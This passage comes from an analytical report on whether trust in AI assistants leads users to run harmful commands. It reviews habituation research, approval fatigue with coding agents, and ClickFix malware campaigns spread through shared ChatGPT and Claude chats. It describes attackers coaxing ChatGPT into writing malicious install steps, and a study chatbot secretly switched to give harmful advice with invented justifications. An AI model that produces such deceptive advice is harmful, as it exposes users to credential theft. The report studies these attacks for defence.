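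Some of the students' ways of checking were unsafe. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024), by the same researchers and apparently with the same 19 students, adds that some habits and ways of checking made people more willing to respond. For example, a person who clicks a link to see whether it is genuine has already done what the attacker wanted. The students were playing a role and had nothing of their own to lose, so these results are a better guide to how people reason than to how often they fall for real attacks.

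Finding out about a mistake seems to help. Zhuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which direct training and a simulated phishing attack both helped people detect phishing, but the simulated attack worked better because people who had been caught became more alert. In Zhuo and colleagues' own model, victims who never learn that they have been tricked carry on as before.

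Habits of deference could be either stronger or weaker in a chat window than in an inbox. Most email users regularly see junk and obvious scams, which remind them that some messages are hostile. Chat users get fewer such reminders because the assistant's answers come from one source that is usually helpful. But a phishing email may need only a click, while running a command the assistant suggests takes several steps, and a person could stop at any of them unless the whole sequence has become automatic.

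### When skipping the check is rational

Skipping checks can be a sensible use of time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users are rational to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it would far outweigh the losses from attacks that it would prevent. He was responding to experts, who often call users lazy for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings. Most security advice, the paper says, "simply offers a poor cost-benefit tradeoff to users" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Rational Ignorance*, 2009).

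Some illustrative figures, which are not estimates of real risks, show how the argument applies to commands. Suppose that a check takes one minute and that the user values their time at $20 an hour, so each check costs about $0.33. Suppose also that running a harmful command costs $3,000 in stolen money and time spent recovering accounts, and that a check always catches a harmful command. If *p* is the chance that a command is harmful, checking pays only when

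3,000 × *p* > 0.33,

which means when *p* is more than about 1 in 9,000. If 1 command in 20,000 is harmful, the expected loss from running one unchecked is $0.15, less than half the cost of a check. A user who never checks is then making the right choice on average, and a security department that tells everyone to check every command is wasting their time.

However, the chance of harm varies between occasions. If 1 in 10 instructions is harmful on a page the user reached through a malicious advertisement, the expected loss per instruction is $300, about 900 times the cost of a check. An average of 1 in 20,000 can easily include such pages. For example, suppose ten of 20,000 instructions come from such pages, and the only harmful instruction is one of those ten. The table compares three rules over all 20,000 instructions.

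| Rule | Number of checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Check everything | 20,000 | $6,600 | $0 | $6,600 |
| Check only after clicking an advertisement of this kind | 10 | $3.30 | $0 | $3.30 |

Never checking costs less than checking everything, as Herley's argument predicts, but both cost far more than checking only on the ten occasions that matter. A user cannot tell a malicious advertisement from an honest one, so they would have to check after clicking any advertisement. Even if that meant 1,000 checks instead of ten, the cost would be only $330.

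The average rate of harmful instructions is a poor guide to risk because attackers choose where to place them. An assistant's faults might turn up in any answer, but an attacker can pay to appear above the search results for a common problem, just when someone wants a command to run. If attackers doubled the number of such pages, the overall rate would rise to about 1 in 10,000, which is still too low to make checking everything worthwhile. A user who looked only at the average would see no reason to change, although the expected loss had doubled. Attackers also have more reason to publish these pages if they know that few people check.

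A user's own experience is little help in estimating the risk. Someone who has run 500 commands without harm can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 500. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 9,000, they would need about 27,000 harmless commands in a row. Even then, the record would cover only the sources they had used so far, and a page they had never visited might carry a quite different risk.

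Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. An employee whose computer gives access to the company's payroll spends their own time on the check, while the employer may lose far more than $3,000 if the command is harmful. With a possible loss of $300,000, a one-minute check is worthwhile if more than about 1 command in 900,000 is harmful. It may still be rational for the employee to skip the check if nobody gives them time for it.

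The low-effort rule in the table requires users to remember how they reached a page and treat it accordingly. Someone who has learned to respond to numbered steps and a copy button may not stop to think about how they got there, since those features look the same on an attacker's page as in the assistant's own window. This habit could be a sensible way to save time on nearly every command they run and still lead them to paste a harmful one.

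## How ignoring routine prompts spreads to security warnings

The habit of pasting whatever appears beside a copy button puts a person at more risk on an attacker's page only if it carries over to that page. Researchers have tested this kind of spread most directly with computer warnings, because they can easily make one message look like another and can tell from a click whether someone heeded it.

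### How people tune out a repeated warning

People start to tune out a warning almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

According to one standard theory, the brain forms a model of a stimulus on first exposure and compares later stimuli with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen, without deciding to or noticing. This suggests changing how the warning looks each time so that it never quite matches. Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated much less to these "polymorphic" warnings.

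In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation by having 15 people lie in a scanner on five consecutive days and look at 260 images, 160 of them security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, for example by turning red or growing larger as they appeared. An eye tracker counted how many times people's gaze came to rest on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that varied. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

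The participants in the scanner did not have to decide whether to take a risk, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that supposedly had no connection with the research team. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They quizzed the students on these rules and warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

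At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and each one had only a slight effect. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973. A student saw roughly 71 warnings over the three weeks, which together would multiply the odds by about 0.15, enough to lower a refusal rate of 87% to about 50%. For the changing warnings, the multiplier was about 0.988, which gives a final rate of about 74%. Both results are close to the students' actual refusal rates.

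Habituation may not be the only reason for the decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who broke the rules had little reason to regret it and may have concluded that the warnings meant nothing. Students who refused an app also had to find another one. But these reasons applied equally to both groups, and the researchers had assigned students to them at random, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that people ignore a warning partly because it always looks the same. The 11-point drop among students with changing warnings could have any of these causes.

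The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. The unchanging warnings kept the same design, but their text differed from app to app, much as an assistant's answers look alike but differ in content.

### From harmless notifications to unfamiliar warnings

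The students tuned out a type of message they had seen many times. In 2019, Vance and colleagues tested whether people also tune out a warning they have not seen before. They had 600 people online sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Participants had ten seconds for each picture and believed the pictures came from live websites. After each one, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. In one case, a security message from the Firefox browser appeared instead, as if one of the websites had triggered it. Some participants saw this message after their first picture, before any notifications, and others saw it after dismissing 14 notifications.

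The researchers used four security messages. The request to know the user's location looked most like the notifications, and the request to install a browser add-on was the next closest. The other two, which looked quite different, offered to save a program and to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry malware. About 60 people saw each message at each point. The table converts the published odds into the share of people who went ahead.

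| Message | Went ahead when it came first | Went ahead after 14 notifications | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | 25% | 46% | 2.60 | 1.20 to 5.62 |
| Install add-on | 25% | 39% | 1.95 | 0.89 to 4.24 |
| Save program | 3% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.14 to 7.34 |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | 0.59 | 0.18 to 1.92 |

The odds are the number of people who went ahead divided by the number who did not. The 14 notifications made the odds of sharing a location 2.60 times as high, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the add-on is weaker, with a p-value of .047 from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .09.

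The two dissimilar messages showed no significant effect, but only about two people in each group of 60 saved the program, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one for sharing a location. The messages also differed in what they asked for. Location requests are common on websites, whereas someone sorting pictures has no reason to open a spreadsheet. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some messages may have seemed out of place. People may have refused the spreadsheet because the request was strange, regardless of how the message looked.

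Participants also seem to have paid less attention to the security messages after the notifications. They moved the mouse about 37% faster, and their average response time to the location request fell from about 4.2 to 3.1 seconds. To check whether participants were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. These participants responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

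People also responded about half a second faster to the offer to save a program, which doesn't fit the pattern so well because the offer looked little like the notifications. Vance and colleagues count this as no effect, although its p-value of .021 is below the usual .05 threshold. Hasty responses may therefore have spread further than risky choices did.

A survey would probably have missed the change, because participants reported similar concern about the security messages whether they had first seen 14 notifications or none. In both this experiment and the app store experiment, people became less careful but still recognized the danger when asked.

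All of this happened within about five minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect builds up or fades over weeks. In December 2025, Vance and colleagues published another paper under nearly the same title, with two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. They again found that habituation to notifications carried over to security warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. They argue that the carryover can happen even to people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

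An earlier paper by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, suggests that people learn not only to overlook messages but also a sequence of actions for dismissing them, which they may then use in the wrong place. The kind of response a warning requires might therefore matter, since having to drag a slider would interrupt that sequence.

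Interruption can also make people inattentive to warnings, even without repetition. Security Magazine describes an experiment at Brigham Young University in which brain activity was much lower when a security message interrupted a task than when people responded to the message alone. In the experiment with 14 notifications, interruption may help explain why a quarter of participants agreed to share their location or install an add-on before they had seen any notifications. It can't explain the notifications' effect, because the security message interrupted everyone.

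### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

An AI agent carries out a task itself, whereas a chat assistant explains how to do it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands and edit files, and many ask for permission first. Their users are in much the same position as the Mac owner, deciding whether to run commands that an AI proposes and that are nearly always harmless.

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. But an approval rate can't show this alone, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were sound. Anthropic points out that users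 reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do not accept everything. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with spotting danger.

A better test is to include a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. In an older experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed.

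The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even at the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may not have cared much, since they were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also did not say that it had randomly assigned the number of earlier requests. If it had not, testers who rushed may have been more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic also had a reason to show that people review commands badly, because it was about to replace most of these requests with automatic checks.

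Code review provides a longer record. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, anyone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in their first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

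Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved. They did find that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, but each person's review count also rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

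The same data offer rare evidence on whether leniency toward one source of code carries over to another. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three agents: 9.8 percentage points for GitHub Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Devin. The rate for a fourth, Cursor, fell by an estimated 10.3 points, but that estimate came from only ten reviewers. The greater leniency does not seem to have spread to code written by people. In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for people's code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

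One would expect this if reviewers had come to treat AI-written code as a single category and relaxed only about that, or if the agents had all improved at about the same time. The comparison with people's code follows reviewers as a group, not individually, so a change in who was reviewing could also have affected it.

Software practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read agents' prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

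Choosing "Always Allow" differs from habituation because the user makes one decision and then has no prompts left to ignore. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the prompt more closely would not have helped, and the same is true of many commands that people paste into Terminal.

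*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which works less well against an attacker who makes harmful actions look normal. The same document mentions work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

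Attention partly recovers after a rest, so giving reviewers a break from the same kind of request may help. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. These proposals are plausible, but the recovery Vance and colleagues measured was only partial, and in their eye-tracking data it shrank as the week went on.

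### From overlooking a warning to following an instruction

The experiments on warnings were designed to measure habituation, in which users fail to respond to a warning, while the claim about assistants is mostly about habit, in which users act on an instruction. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues write that habituation, unlike habit, is involuntary and need not lead to any action.

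Habituation alone could not make anyone paste a command, because a person who did not notice an instruction would do nothing. Ignoring a warning is dangerous only because the easiest way to dismiss it is often to click the button that allows the risky action.

Habituation could still make a harmful instruction more likely to succeed. After the Mac owner pastes the attacker's command, the computer asks for a password, as it does when the owner installs ordinary software. The results on warnings apply fairly directly to this request, because it looks like many harmless ones. Habituation may also make people less likely to notice details in the command, such as an unfamiliar web address.

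In the 2019 experiment, participants had clicked "continue" 14 times before they saw the security message. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have responded faster because they had learned where to click, which makes the result harder to attribute to habituation. That explanation would also make the experiment more relevant to assistants, because a learned action spreading from harmless messages to a risky one is close to what the claim requires. However, the action was a single click, which is less than it takes to run a command.

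People also have different reasons for paying attention to warnings and instructions. A warning interrupts what they are trying to do, so they want it gone, whereas an instruction is what they were looking for, and they have to read at least some of it to follow it. They therefore have more opportunity to notice that something is wrong with an instruction, but perhaps less inclination to look.

The research on warnings makes it plausible that habits of following an assistant carry over to other sources, but doesn't show that they do. A direct test would replace the notifications with useful instructions from an assistant. Some participants would follow 14 of the assistant's instructions before seeing a suspicious one from another source, and others would see the suspicious one first.

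Changing the appearance of warnings repeatedly worked, but this remedy would be harder to apply to instructions. A software company can change how its own warnings look, but not how an attacker's page looks. An assistant's developer could vary the format of its answers so that users don't associate pasting commands with one familiar layout. None of these studies tested this, and users might get used to pasting commands from any layout.

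## Malicious instructions published on assistants' own websites

An attacker who publishes a shared chat gets the assistant's real layout and web address without having to imitate them. Attackers repeatedly used such pages to spread malware from late 2025 to the autumn of 2026. These campaigns leave little doubt about the last step of the claim, that attackers supply harmful instructions in a form familiar to assistants' users. It is much less clear whether anyone followed the instructions because an assistant had helped them before.

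Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Push Security's *InstallFix*, an article from March 2026, ends with an invitation to watch a demonstration of the company's product. The technical findings are fairly reliable, because other researchers can examine the same pages and malware, and several firms have found similar attacks. The companies' explanations of why victims complied deserve more caution, since they rarely include data about the victims.

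### How ClickFix works

A ClickFix attack depends on the user running the harmful command, so the attacker has to give them a reason to run it. The attacker usually shows a fake CAPTCHA with a button that copies the command, and instructs the user to paste it into Terminal or its Windows equivalent.

The short command downloads a longer set of commands from the attacker's server and runs them immediately. Attackers often encode the server's address as a string of apparently random letters and numbers, so even a visitor who reads the command can't tell which server it contacts.

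This method also avoids some of the computer's defenses. When a Mac user opens a newly downloaded app, a built-in feature called Gatekeeper checks it and may display a warning. According to Huntress, Gatekeeper does not inspect commands of this kind, so the user sees no warning.

ClickFix was common before attackers began using shared chats. Microsoft (2025) reported in August that it had grown in popularity over the previous year, with campaigns aimed at thousands of targets. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) describes five separate clusters of attacks that all used a fake test to check whether visitors were human. By then, many unconnected criminal groups were using ClickFix as a standard template.

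### From a search to stolen passwords

The attackers behind the disk-space pages of December 2025 first needed a ChatGPT conversation that recommended their command. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) explains how attackers produced one in a similar campaign, which offered a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser. They prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, removed earlier parts of the conversation that might have aroused suspicion, and published the rest with ChatGPT's Share feature.

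Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi, of the consultancy Kroll, investigated a case in which the victim had wanted to fix the sound on a Mac. They asked ChatGPT what prompt had started the malicious chat, and it replied, "Follow this method to get your Mac sound working again". When they tried to recreate the chat, they got a safety message. The wording suggests that the attackers gave ChatGPT the harmful method and had it write up the steps, although ChatGPT's account of somebody else's prompt is weak evidence.

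The attackers then had to get people to see the chat. Huntress found the disk-space chats near the top of Google's results for several versions of the question, including "free up storage on Mac", and concluded that the attackers had manipulated the search rankings. The attackers seem to have bought advertisements as well, since the Eclectic Light Company clicked a sponsored result, and Kaspersky and Kroll traced their cases to Google advertisements.

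The disk-space chat included an assurance that the command would not touch personal data. ChatGPT displayed a notice above shared chats that the page was a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user. Visitors who read and understood this notice would have known that a stranger had helped shape the advice.

After the victim in Huntress's case pasted the command, a script prompted them for the "System Password" in the Terminal window, not in the Mac's real password box. The script silently tested what the victim typed. Once it had the right password, it used it to take full control of the computer, then installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS).

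AMOS collects passwords saved in browsers and in the Mac's keychain, along with the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. It also looks for cryptocurrency, and if it finds either of two popular wallet apps, it replaces the app with a fake that prompts the owner for their recovery phrase, which is enough to take the money. AMOS packs everything it collects into one file and sends it to the attackers. If the victim shuts AMOS down, a second program restarts it within a second.

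The attackers used existing malware, AMOS, which criminals rent out as a service. Sophos, another security company, reported that AMOS accounted for almost 40% of the company's Mac protection updates in 2025. Huntress had not seen anyone deliver AMOS through AI-style troubleshooting advice before.

### From shared chats to fake apps

By March 2026, attackers were also using Claude's website. Claude users can publish an "artifact", a document or small program that Claude has generated, as a web page. Push Security described attackers using hijacked Google advertising to promote artifacts that looked like Mac utilities but contained harmful commands.

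Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers a longer operation, from April 8 to June 14, 2026. Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames in six waves over what it called seven weeks, although the dates span nearly ten. Ninety-two were on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service, where the attackers imitated the download pages of Claude and other software. On May 6 the attackers began moving to shared chats on claude.ai, and they used only those chats in the final wave. The chats contained installation steps supposedly written by "Apple Support" or "Corda Team", including a command that installed the password stealer MacSync. Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats and began adding protections against further abuse.

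Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, described a different trick that Push Security found in May. ChatGPT can display a working web page from code, and attackers used this feature to publish a fake outage notice on chatgpt.com. The notice cited heavy traffic and offered a desktop app as an alternative. Its download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another website, where visitors got malware. An automated security scanner visiting that website received a page about an unrelated virtual-reality company.

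In July, people who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app found an artifact on claude.ai that looked like the app's download page. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* explains that every artifact carried a notice calling its content "user-generated and unverified". Visitors who clicked through anyway downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control their computer. Anthropic removed the artifact, but Huntress was still seeing infections from the same download site in August.

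The "Plus 5.6" attack followed in September 2026 and used a custom version of ChatGPT (a Custom GPT). Zorz (2026) explains in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* that people found the Custom GPT through sponsored results when they searched Google for "chatgpt". It replied that the service was unavailable and gave them a link to a "Backup Domain", which was the fake CAPTCHA, hosted on Google Sites. OpenAI removed the Custom GPT, but the attackers soon published another.

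The table shows what the companies reported about the size of each campaign.

| Campaign | Reported by | What visitors had to do | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-space chats, December 2025 | Huntress | Paste a command | One victim, no total |
| Atlas browser chat, 2025 | Kaspersky | Paste a command | None |
| Mac sound chat, undated | Nagar and colleagues | Paste a command | One case, no total |
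| Claude artifacts posing as Mac utilities, by March 2026 | Push Security | Paste a command | Over 15,000 views |
| GitLab pages and Claude shared chats, April to June 2026 | Trend Micro | Paste a command | About 2,500 visits |
| Fake ChatGPT outage, May 2026 | Maharaj | Download a program | None |
| Claude artifact posing as a download page, July 2026 | Huntress | Download a program | Over 7,000 views, at least 29 organizations infected |
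| Custom GPTs, September 2026 | Zorz | Follow a link, then paste a command | At least 40 incidents, two of them confirmed as coming through a Custom GPT |

Some of these numbers can overstate the known harm from these attacks. Trend Micro wrote of "over 2,000 victims", but its figures count traffic to the malicious pages, and it did not report how many visitors ran the command. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) gives the September total as at least 40 infections but omits that Huntress had traced only two to a Custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the same Google Sites domain some other way.

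The July figures come closest to a success rate, since TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (2026) gives both views and infections. Dividing the 29 infections by the 7,000 views gives about 0.4%. The true rate could be much higher, because Huntress could see infections only among the organizations it monitors, while the views came from everyone.

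*Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports on 1,258 submissions involving fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides. They were submitted to a sandbox, a service that opens suspicious files and links in isolation to see what they do. One attack can produce many submissions or none, so the count is a poor measure of how many people fell for the fakes.

The campaigns also differ in how well they fit the claim. The disk-space and sound chats fit it closely, because the victims wanted help with a small problem and followed what looked like an assistant's answer. But most of the later victims were looking for an AI product. In Trend Micro's data, 82.8% of the traffic came from lures aimed at people searching for AI development tools. Someone who wants to install Claude and follows a guide signed "Apple Support" may be trusting Apple, and may never have used Claude. The people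 who downloaded a fake app in May or July fell for a trick that has fooled computer users for decades.

### The claim that AI tools made pasting normal

Maharaj argues that AI tools have "normalized command-line installation workflows" for people who lack the experience to tell a legitimate command from a malicious one, and that the attacks exploit this.

Push Security had set out the reasoning in March. Many popular programming tools, such as Homebrew, come with instructions to copy one line from a website into Terminal. Experienced engineers once warned beginners against this, but it became the standard way to install such tools. Then AI led people without technical training to use the same kind of software.

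Expel's *InstallFix* points out that Claude Code's official documentation tells users to copy a line of code and run it in their terminal. Attackers could therefore clone the page and change little except the command. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude Code install pages hit Windows and Mac users with infostealers* (2026) also blames install guides for the habit of pasting commands.

Push Security's claim is about how people install AI tools, whereas the claim about dependable help and deference concerns what people do with an assistant's answers. Most people install a given tool once or twice, too rarely to form a habit. But a single installation could teach them, correctly, that reputable companies ask customers to paste commands, and this would make an attacker's install page look normal.

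It also makes the usual safety advice harder to follow. Zorz tells readers that no legitimate website will ask them to paste something into Terminal, but the official instructions for installing Claude Code involve doing so. Huntress's version, which Palmer quotes, is narrower and more accurate: no legitimate website asks visitors to paste a command to prove they are human. That rule would have protected the people who reached the fake CAPTCHA in September, but not those who followed a fake installation guide in the spring.

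Push Security published no data to support its claim. It did not report whether the people who reached these pages were inexperienced, or whether they had installed other AI tools in the same way. Other companies describe the targets differently. Trend Micro believes the attackers were after technically proficient users, who are comfortable with commands and so less suspicious of them. Kaspersky describes people who are curious about AI but have little experience with it.

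All three descriptions could be right about different campaigns. If Kaspersky is right about the Atlas victims, they had not had months of good answers from an assistant, so such answers cannot be the main reason they complied. More experience might have protected them, since a regular ChatGPT user is more likely to recognize a shared chat as somebody else's conversation.

Nagar and colleagues came closer to the claim about deference when they wrote that people's trust in tools like ChatGPT makes them likely to follow instructions without verifying them. To show how serious this could be, they cited adoption figures, such as 22% of workers using ChatGPT daily. Those figures show that many people could be exposed, but not that any have stopped checking.

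### Explanations that don't depend on an assistant's help

Fake CAPTCHA pages are the clearest evidence that ClickFix works without an assistant. Maharaj mentions attackers who planted ClickFix pages on more than 700 websites, including some that belong to Harvard and Oxford. People who pasted commands from those pages were not following anything that looked like a chatbot's advice.

Assistants could still make matters worse, because a shared chat might persuade a larger share of its visitors than a fake CAPTCHA does. A command that promises to free up disk space offers to solve a problem the visitor really has. Huntress, Trend Micro and Push Security did not report what share of visitors ran the command on either kind of page, so their reports can't show whether the chats were more persuasive.

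People also copied commands from websites long before they could get them from chatbots. Huntress names Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), Apple's support forums and Reddit as places where users routinely find commands to paste. It gives no figures, but if it is right, many of the victims may have picked up the habit elsewhere. Assistants may have spread the habit to people who would never have searched a programming forum. They may also have removed a safeguard, because forum users can warn each other that a command is dangerous, while a shared chat shows only what the attacker chose to publish.

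People may also have followed the instructions because the web address was genuine. Someone who has learned to check the address before trusting a page would find nothing wrong with chatgpt.com or claude.ai. Attackers had already used other trusted websites this way. Kaspersky lists malicious documents on Dropbox, phishing in Google Docs and cryptocurrency scams in Google Forms.

In the campaign Trend Micro reported, the same attackers used imitation pages first and the real claude.ai later, which allows a rough comparison of the two. The table shows the average daily traffic in each wave.

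| Wave | Dates in 2026 | Where the pages were | Visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 8–13 | GitLab | 753 | 126 |
| 2 | April 14–21 | GitLab | 246 | 31 |
| 3 | April 22–28 | GitLab | 652 | 93 |
| 4 | April 29–May 5 | GitLab | 248 | 35 |
| 5 | May 6–14 | Almost all on claude.ai | 294 | 33 |
| 6 | May 21–June 14 | claude.ai | 337 | 13 |

The two claude.ai waves averaged fewer visits than the four GitLab waves, about 19 a day compared with 68. About three-quarters of all visits went to pages that neither used Claude's address nor looked like a chat. However, traffic depends heavily on how much attackers spend on ads and how quickly Google removes the ads, and Trend Micro did not report either.

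The attackers stayed on claude.ai for more than a month despite the lower traffic, which suggests that the move had some other advantage. A larger share of visitors may have pasted the command. Or the pages may have lasted longer, because security software treats claude.ai as safe and is less likely to block it. In that case, the attacks could have become more successful without any change in how much people trusted what they read.

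The popularity of AI brands may also account for much of the trend. On May 5, 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected 4,500 emails that claimed to come from ChatGPT and asked people to update their payment details. They were part of a broader campaign that sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. The emails were ordinary phishing for credit card numbers and included no troubleshooting steps or commands. Criminals imitate companies with many customers, so attacks using the names of ChatGPT and Claude would have become more common even if assistants had no effect on users' habits.

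### Data that would separate the explanations

Nagar and colleagues used the victim's Chrome history to find out how they reached the malicious chat. Investigators may already have similar records from other cases, which could show how often each victim had used ChatGPT in the preceding months. With enough cases, investigators could test whether regular users were more likely to paste the command.

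Investigators should compare victims with people who opened the same page and left. Regular users probably search for AI tools more often, so they see more of the malicious advertisements. Suppose that 200 regular users and 50 occasional users reach a page, and that 10% of each group paste the command. Regular users would make up 20 of the 25 victims, even though their experience had no effect on whether they pasted it.

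To separate the effect of the format from that of the address, researchers could publish the same harmless command as a chat and as an ordinary article, each on both an assistant's real website and an unknown one. If the address matters most, a larger share of readers should paste the command from the two pages on the real website. If people will paste commands from almost anywhere, the share should be about the same for all four pages.

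If assistants have trained their users to defer, more people should follow the malicious instructions in the chat version than in the article, and the difference should be largest among people who have used assistants the most. An equally large difference among first-time users would suggest that the chat format itself is the cause.

If 2% of people pasted the command from the article and 4% from the chat, the experiment would need about 1,100 visitors to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding out whether the difference was larger among regular users would take several times as many. The fake Claude download page got more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it, so an assistant's own developer could probably find enough people. A security company would find it harder to learn this from real attacks on its customers. Push Security, for example, blocks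 the page before the customer can interact with it, so it never learns whether that person would have pasted the command.

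## What users do when the assistant itself gives harmful advice

A person reading a shared chat could notice that it is somebody else's conversation. If an attacker tampers with the assistant or plants text for it to repeat, the harmful advice appears in the user's own conversation, where there is no such clue. The web address and layout are genuine, and the user has relied on this assistant before. The attack could therefore work even if the user's habit of deference does not extend to new sources.

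### A chatbot that turned harmful after three tasks

In the experiment closest to the claim, a chatbot gave people good advice first and harmful advice afterwards. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, paid 15 people who were not cybersecurity professionals $45 each to set up a laptop with the chatbot's help. The researchers told participants that the study was evaluating the chatbot, and asked them to imagine that a new employer had sent them the laptop and a chatbot trained to give security advice.

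Each participant had five tasks: choosing a password, setting up antivirus software, configuring the firewall (which controls what network traffic can reach the computer), deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting how soon the screen locks. They worked on a real copy of Windows, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they said they did.

For the first three tasks, the chatbot used a model the researchers had trained to give good advice. For the last two, they secretly switched to one trained to give harmful advice and invent reasons for it. They rotated the order of the tasks, so each topic came with harmful advice for six people and good advice for nine.

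Eight participants followed all the harmful advice they received, and four followed some of it. Several thought particular answers were wrong, but nobody concluded that someone had tampered with the chatbot.

With only 15 participants, these figures are very imprecise. If eight of 15 people follow all the harmful advice, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The paper's counts also don't quite match. It reports that people completed 16 of the 30 harmful tasks using the bad advice, but eight people following both pieces of advice and four following one would make 20. Unfinished tasks might explain the difference. The researchers also lost three participants' activity logs, so they relied on those participants' own accounts.

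### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

After each task, participants rated the trustworthiness of the chatbot's instructions from 1 to 5. Lit and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as trust and a 1 or 2 as distrust. They classified a 3 as one or the other using the person's comments, chat and actions. The table leaves out a few cases that the paper did not classify.

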